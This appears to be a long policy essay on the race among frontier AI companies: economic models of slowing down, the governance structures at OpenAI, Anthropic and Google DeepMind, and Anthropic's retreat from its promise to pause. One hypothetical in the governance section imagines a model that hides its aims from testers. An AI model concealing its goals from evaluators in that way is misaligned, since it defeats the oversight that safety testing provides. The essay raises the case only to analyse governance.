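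The limits look generous because profits in the example grow slowly. If growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times faster, which is conceivable with superhuman AI, the 11-month limit would shrink to about five weeks. An evaluator who could tell rivals how fast a company's internal work was moving would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for this role. An evaluator who reports only safety incidents would help much less.

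Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper covers companies whose decision to stop is permanent. They find that if each company takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because whoever stops first falls behind while the danger continues. They also find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each company thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop.

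More transparency doesn't always help, however. When two companies can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, each has less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate trust, a small improvement in detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, while a larger improvement restores it.

Companies may also stop racing on their own, but too late to do much good. In one of the paper's examples, two companies can observe each other perfectly, and both eventually stop. With the settings from one of the paper's charts and a time unit of one year, they stop after about three and a half years, with a 78% chance of disaster before then. If speed had no effect on market share, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

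### Three companies and one prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering behind AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research throughout the takeoff. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

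Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more of this knowledge, but it also spends more months running models that might already be dangerous. Slowing down reduces the total danger only if the extra knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it, as happens with Gan's main settings.

The companies go faster than they would under a common rule that set one research share for all three, for two reasons. The first is an externality, since a catastrophe at any company ruins all three but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The second is the contest for the prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by 2.5.

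Gan measures these forces by calculating how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger to be worth accepting. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. If all companies follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits later. For a racing company, the externality adds 0.5 points and the contest adds 7.5, so the company would need a reduction of about 8.3 points, 33 times as much.

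| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If the common rule also required companies to spend 25% of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

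The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal that gives them "for the sake of example". Gan then set competition just strong enough for companies to choose to race at that speed. The other rows are outputs that show what would change if those inputs were right, so none of these figures is an estimate of the real danger.

The 69-month result also depends on compute continuing to double every six months. It is hard to see who would pay for compute to grow about 2,900-fold over that period while companies used almost none of it to build better models. The last row is more realistic for a government that worries about foreign competitors, and in that case the common rule removes much less of the danger.

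### What one company achieves by slowing down

Gan also works out what happens if one company slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. The last two columns below come from applying the model's formulas to those results.

| Slower company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one company slows | If all three slow | Slower company's chance of the prize | Change in its expected payoff |
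| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% | −2% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% | −4% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% | −21% |

If only one of three competing companies nearly stops its capability research, the reduction in risk is just 27% of what it would be if all three did. That company almost certainly loses the prize, and each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles. If all three followed the same limit, each company's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is when they race. But a voluntary promise wouldn't hold, because each company could gain by speeding up again.

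Moderate restraint looks considerably better. A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by seven percentage points and loses only about 2% of its expected payoff. The loss is small because delay also makes the company more likely to survive to receive that payoff. An executive who gives even modest weight to the rest of the world should find that a good trade. However, the calculation leaves out lost revenue from customers, which is most of the financial cost of a pause.

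The benefits of slowing alone depend heavily on how the danger arises. Gan assumes that each company's research causes a third of the danger. If one company nearly stopped and its rivals didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 61%. Their reaction would lower it by only four more points. If the danger came from the world's most capable AI, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a company level with its rivals would achieve almost nothing by slowing down unless they followed.

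Rivals might even speed up when one company slows down. In Gan's model, they respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The main scenario sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so it is poor evidence about how real rivals would respond.

### How much depends on the assumed danger

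If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also matters less. When Gan removes it first, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks by 69%, compared with 91% in the main scenario. When Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 20% of the gap, so the split between the two forces depends partly on the order in which they are removed.

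If the danger is below about 12%, impatience and the externality would be enough to make companies go at least as fast as they do in the race, even without the contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, though their questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

The strength of the contest matters at least as much, and nobody knows how much of an advantage a head start will give. If that advantage is half as large, racing companies take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is twice as large, they take under 15 months and the chance is 81%.

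In the model, the companies could end the race without any limit on speed if they published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, because each one's research would move all three forward together. Each would therefore take the full danger of its own work into account and slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Publishing takes time, which gives the publisher a head start, and companies would be tempted to keep their best findings private. Foreign rivals could read whatever was published. If only one company published, it would give its findings to rivals and receive nothing in return.

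### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can sustain itself when the danger is high, while Gan finds that it is weak unless a rule binds everyone. Their assumptions about the level of danger don't explain the difference. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.92 a year. With a safety threshold rising at 0.6 of full speed, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model would keep racing permanently at that hazard only if a company's own progress multiplied its profits more than tenfold a year. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, that progress would have to raise profits by more than about 62% a year.

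| Assumption | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of speed | Companies can change it at any time | Each company chooses once |
| Reward | Profits that continue indefinitely | A prize at the end of the takeoff |
| Source of danger | The more capable company | Every company |
| A safe speed | Yes, at or below the threshold | None; some danger always remains |
| Number of companies | Two | Three |

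The first two assumptions probably matter most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that breaks away can expect its rival to race against it for years. In Gan's model, companies can't retaliate because they never revise their choices. Even if they could, the threat of retaliation would weaken near the end of the takeoff, when little time was left to carry it out. Gan acknowledges that letting companies respond over time could change the results.

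Real companies watch each other's releases and can move compute between projects within months, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. But if executives expect one decisive prize within a year or two, their situation is closer to the one Gan describes. Fast growth favours racing in both. Anthropic's 14-fold revenue growth is above even the tenfold limit, though better AI models were probably only part of the reason. This suggests that mutual restraint has a better chance early in the takeoff than late, although the danger is easier to see late.

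Both models also leave out politics. If a leading company gave up billions of dollars because it feared its own technology, it might convince governments and the public of the danger in a way that warnings haven't. It would be much more convincing if it could point to specific evidence. If it cited vague concerns and restarted a few months later with little to show for the pause, people might take the next warning less seriously.

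### Making the decision

A company can make this decision with four estimates.

For a company that is ahead, the useful figure is how long its nearest rival would take to catch up if the company stopped. This can differ a lot from how far behind the rival is today. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it learns so much from American models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a six-month gap and that one-year estimate to calculate that a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Rival frontier companies are probably closer to that case than to China's.

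A pause removes the danger of training stronger models, but current models stay in use and can still cause harm. Any further benefit depends on the company's safety research. Under the settings in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company that puts all its compute into safety halves the hazard of later models every 2.9 months. A 4.4-month pause would cut that hazard by about 65%, or by about 41% if the research were half as productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the company should at least have a list of experiments that are ready to run.

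A company deciding whether to slow down alone needs to know how many weeks rivals would take to confirm that it had slowed down, and how soon it would notice if they sped up. Public releases are a poor guide to a company's pace, because the important work may be on models that no outsider has seen.

Executives' statements are some evidence that rivals would follow a company that slowed down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But a company can say this without slowing down, so it is better evidence if a rival has actually delayed a model or let evaluators in. With the payoffs in Gan's main scenario, nearly stopping is worth the risk as long as the chance that both rivals will match it for the whole takeoff is above about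 8%.

The estimates point to one of three choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- |
| Slow down alone | The company leads, and the safety work it needs fits within its lead. A moderate slowdown can also make sense without a lead if the company's own research adds much of the danger. |
| Slow down on condition that rivals do too | The work needs more time than the lead allows, but rivals could confirm the slowdown quickly and have reason to follow. |
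| Continue for now | The company is behind, rivals couldn't see it slow down or wouldn't follow, or it has no safety work that extra time would help. |

Amodei hopes that slowing down would allow a year or two for safety work. A 4.4-month lead is too short for that, so a company with this aim has to make its rivals a conditional offer. The company should specify what it will stop doing, how rivals can check, and when it will resume if they don't follow. A deadline limits its loss if they refuse. A company that continues can still make itself ready to use a later pause by admitting evaluators and preparing experiments.

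The company should repeat the estimates every month or so, because a lead that was long enough when the pause began may become too short. Compute keeps growing during a pause, which helps a rival catch up faster. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower initially needs 12 months to overtake a halted leader. After two years it needs less than six, even if neither country has advanced in the meantime.

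## Choosing who controls the company

A company can slow down only if someone has the authority to order a slowdown and stays in the job long enough to carry it out. Suppose a frontier company finishes a model that would add $200 billion to its value, and its safety team reports that the model hides its aims from testers. The chief executive wants to release it anyway, and most of the staff own shares. If the company hasn't already settled who makes the final decision, everyone in the argument will know how much money they would lose by stopping.

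The founders therefore have to choose in advance who can decide to give up the profit, and who can dismiss those people. The second choice is harder because shareholders who can cancel a veto will probably do so when it would cost them the most money, but people whom nobody can remove may misuse their power for decades.

### A non-profit with capped investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so it had no shareholders who might object to caution. It soon needed more money for compute than donors would give. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investment, but left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could not vote to remove them. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

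A cap on investors' returns can change which plan they prefer. Suppose a careful plan returns 60 times their money, while a rushed plan has a 50% chance of returning 300 times and a 50% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the rushed plan returns 150 times their money on average, so they prefer to rush. If returns are capped at 100 times, the rushed plan returns only 50 times on average, so they prefer the careful plan.

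The cap had no effect on smaller gambles. Investors choosing between a certain fivefold return and an even chance of a twentyfold one would still have wanted to rush. Now that the cap is gone, OpenAI's investors gain from every extra dollar of profit.

### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

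The board's legal power took effect immediately, but the directors couldn't hold the company together afterwards. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there, outside the non-profit's control. If the directors had held out, they might have lost OpenAI without slowing AI development much.

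The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, explains that Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost $20–26 billion of market value in the following months, overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the partner permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter argue that the independent directors hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, and that OpenAI's directors did the same. Altman still runs OpenAI, while the directors most concerned about safety have left.

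Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors, and the third is Anthropic, so the pattern rests on two cases. OpenAI's case is also a poor test of a safety veto, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust prompted the dismissal, rather than concerns about safety. It is better evidence of what a board needs besides the legal right to dismiss someone, since the directors gave staff little explanation and had no successor whom the staff would accept. A board that expects to use that right could prepare an explanation and a successor in advance, and it would be in a stronger position if investors had no right to continue the work without the board.

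### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the company. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this is stronger protection than earlier proposals offered, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants.

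Ordinarily, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal safety group. The safety committee has to step in to change that decision. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so largely the same people would have to overrule a decision they had already accepted. Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

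Fried worries instead that investors can't restrain the foundation's directors any better than they could in 2023. He expects the current directors to do nothing drastic but says a structure has to work for their successors too. He and Aprill could both be right, since a board may be too timid under one set of directors and reckless under the next.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued over its shift from charity to business. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. That same month, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. OpenAI's 2025 structure remains in place, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware are the outsiders best placed to enforce it. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms before a stock-market listing.

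### The AGI clause as a form of control

The clause that ended Microsoft's rights at AGI once also let OpenAI's non-profit board decide when AGI had arrived, and then keep the new technology from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. But using this power would have meant cutting off the company that supplied much of OpenAI's money and compute, based on a definition of AGI vague enough to argue about for years.

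OpenAI's directors lost part of that power in 2025, when an independent panel gained the right to check any declaration of AGI, and lost the rest in April 2026, when fixed dates replaced the test. If OpenAI builds superhuman AI before Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, the licence appears to cover it. The directors might never have dared to use the power, but Microsoft no longer has to fear a sudden declaration. The change also removed OpenAI's financial incentive to declare AGI early.

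### What a public benefit corporation promises

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the public interest. Delaware law is lenient about how they do this. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve.

Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so people the company endangers have no claim under this duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A wealthy critic could buy enough shares to sue, but would then have to persuade a judge that the directors' decision was close to irrational.

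The legal form is more useful for defending a cautious board. Directors who turn down $100 billion to avoid a disaster can cite their duty to the public if shareholders sue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower for this reason. But the law also protects directors who go ahead with the release, as long as they weighed the danger first.

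A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed this with a simple majority of the voting shares, unless the company's charter requires more. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI had dropped a similar status in Nevada in 2024.

### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose most of its directors. The trust holds a single share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Four trustees were in office in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal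 Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, so they depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

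The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 divides votes and profits among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
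| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Their Class F vote doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new stock. A majority of the founders decides how to cast it, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders determine the result.

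A founder can give away 98% of those shares and keep a say. If all seven did so, they would still control the general vote while together owning about 0.2% of Anthropic. The Class F share lapses only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could still decide the general vote.

After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's share does not expire. When the founders' share lapses, the trust will have more influence over the company than any other single party, and public shareholders will elect the other directors.

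The trust can lose its board majority when it leaves seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Until the trust filled the seat, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have won a vote that split the board along those lines, because he could break a tie.

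### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade their directors or replace them. The directors could then order the chief executive to stop, or dismiss him. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to leave such a decision to the board.

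That process could take too long if management planned to release a model within days. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Early notice gives the trust time to act, but only if the charter requires notice for the action in question.

For years, outsiders couldn't tell how easily shareholders could get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised that concern in 2024. Days before Anthropic's IPO prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic then published the trust agreement as one of the prospectus's 33 exhibits. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026)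 lists them.

Under the terms that Fried and Reiter studied before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried considers this the best feature of Anthropic's design. He argues that trustees who fear removal will compromise and so avoid the kind of fight that OpenAI's directors lost. But this would make the trust weakest when investors had the most to lose from caution, as they would if superhuman AI seemed close.

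Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees would do this through their Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The stock has no cash value, and employees lose it if they go to work for a rival.

Changing the structure still takes agreement from several parties, so neither public shareholders nor the founders can abolish the trust on their own. But an alliance of executives and staff brought Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic's trust is therefore well protected against investors who want faster growth, but much less protected against a company united behind its chief executive. If the staff sided with the trustees, the founders could not overrule them this way, so the trustees have good reason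 to get to know the employees before any dispute begins.

### The case for and against founder control

Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

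Supporters argue that founders with secure votes can accept losses that other shareholders would refuse. Anthropic's new shareholders paid a price based on fast growth, so a long pause could cost them much of their money. Without the trust and the founders' share of the votes, an investment fund could buy stock, campaign against the pause and replace the directors who ordered it. Founder votes also make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the company and its models. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

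Financial returns give investors little reason to fear companies with several share classes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, found that technology companies with this structure beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures, which Lichtenberg cites, don't measure safety, and they probably reflect selection to some extent, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control.

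The case against founder control is that four people can decide the general vote at a company that warns of catastrophe, and no outsider can vote them out. The founders may also misjudge how cautious they are being. Each one's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a delay would cost them a lot too, even though they have pledged to give most of it away. Voting control protects them from impatient shareholders but not from competition. If they believe their company is safer than its competitors, they may also feel a duty to win the race.

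Founders who can't be outvoted can move faster than shareholders want, as well as slower. Zuckerberg can commit Meta to enormous spending on superintelligence because no coalition of other investors can outvote him. Founder control therefore gives more weight to the founders' judgment, whether they favour speed or caution. At Anthropic it may well favour caution for now, since the company's leaders have called for pacing and share control with a trust. Anthropic's example is a weak argument for founder control in general, and it gets weaker as the company's leaders or their views change.

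A company could give founders narrower powers and still keep much of the benefit. It could give them extra votes only to defend a board's decision to delay a model. It could also make the special share expire after a fixed period unless other shareholders renewed it. Large investors often ask for such a limit, commonly seven years. Anthropic's share lapses only when founders leave, which could take decades.

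Rijo also found in the exhibits that two charities have given Dario Amodei the permanent right to vote their Anthropic shares. This adds little to the concentration of power while the founders' share exists, but it could matter more after that share lapses.

### A laboratory inside a listed company

Google DeepMind is part of Google, and no foundation or trust controls it. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its main AI research team in 2023. Hassabis reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. DeepMind spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like that of a non-profit, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

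Alphabet is large and earns most of its money from advertising, so it could pay for a long pause at DeepMind more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI could pay for their own. However, Hassabis would need the support of executives who are also responsible for keeping up with OpenAI. If they refused, he could resign or speak out, but he couldn't appeal to an independent body with power over the company.

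Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so a cautious board could not cite a public purpose in its charter. Its directors could probably still defend a pause in AI development, because courts let boards judge what serves shareholders in the long run, and a catastrophe would harm them. Page and Brin could use their votes to protect directors who ordered a pause, or to replace them.

### One checklist for three companies

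| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a training run or release? | The chief executive and the company's board; the foundation's safety committee can halt releases | The chief executive and the board; the trust can act only through its directors | Hassabis, Pichai and Alphabet's board |
| Who appoints them? | The foundation appoints the company's directors, who choose the chief executive | The trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three; the board chooses the chief executive | Alphabet's management appoints the laboratory's head; shareholders elect Alphabet's board, and Page and Brin have about half the votes |
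| Who can dismiss them? | The foundation can remove any company director; investors can't remove the foundation's directors | The trust can remove its four directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Alphabet's management can replace Hassabis; its board can replace Pichai |
| Who can change the rules? | The foundation and company, within their agreements with two attorneys general | The founders' votes decide most general matters; changes to the trust need several parties | Alphabet's management for the laboratory's rules; its board and shareholders for the company's charter |
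| What information do they receive? | The safety committee reviews safety procedures, and one foundation director observes the company's board | Two directors form a safety and risk committee; the charter before the listing gave the trust advance notice of some actions | Internal safety councils and Alphabet's board rely mainly on what management and staff report |

OpenAI gives outsiders the clearest power to halt a release, but that power is less independent than it looks because the company's two boards share members. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business but must act through directors. At Google DeepMind, everyone who can order a stop also has a duty to Alphabet's business.

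The information row is the hardest for outsiders to fill in. Aprill notes that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, and a committee's formal powers are of little use if it learns of problems late. Anthropic's structure gives some cause for concern. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance.

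Control over releases also comes too late for some dangers. A company may use a new model only for its own research and never release it, yet recursive self-improvement would make such models the most important ones to check. None of the three companies has clearly given a body outside management the power to stop a training run. A company could do so by requiring a safety committee's consent before any run above a set amount of compute. The head of safety should report test results directly to that committee, and the chief executive should need the committee's agreement to dismiss the head of safety.

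## Writing safety commitments that survive competition

A committee that can stop a training run still needs to know when to stop it. Frontier companies try to decide this in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This lets a company set its rules before it knows how much money a stop would cost. But the company can also rewrite those rules later, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

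### The parts of a commitment

A trigger brings a commitment into force, and someone has to judge from a test whether the trigger has happened. The company must then take a stated action until an exit clause releases it, and it should face a penalty if it breaks the commitment.

The table breaks down one promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its current policy on 2 December. The promise applies when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

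| Part | What Anthropic has promised |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| Test | Whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress |
| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy |
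| Action | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment "as needed" to get one |
| Exit | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Penalty | None fixed; Anthropic investigates reported breaches itself and updates its board |

Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

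This is hard to measure, and Anthropic has already come close to the threshold. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluation group METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

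When an estimate could be 1.97 or 2.03, whoever makes it has a lot of power. Even a clear 2.1 might not have obliged Anthropic to delay anything, because the promise applies only if no competitor is close, and OpenAI's models were gaining on Anthropic's that summer. Anthropic has since said it activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report published on the eve of Anthropic's listing and cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

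### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote to that version added that Anthropic "might decide to lower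 the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The policy did change behaviour. To meet the policy's third safety level, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and turned them on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic left the fourth level and above largely undefined, and its models were getting close to the thresholds for those levels.

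According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the company judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from the stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

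The main reason Anthropic gave was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others trained models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were no longer conclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial would finish only after more powerful models had come out.

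In the post, Anthropic also blamed slow government action and safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was behind the decision, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

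In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely responded that it had broken its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics are right on the most important point, which is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back in the case where it matters most, when rivals don't hold back. The old footnote had already weakened the promise in that case, but only if a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had tested it. In its favour, Anthropic changed the text openly and explained why, which is much better than secretly breaking a promise it kept on paper.

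### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The change came up again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of using safety as a brand even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision as evidence.

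Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's safety claims are misleading, but probably not on what the company should do instead. "Weakened" is an accurate description of the February change, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and defended it at length.

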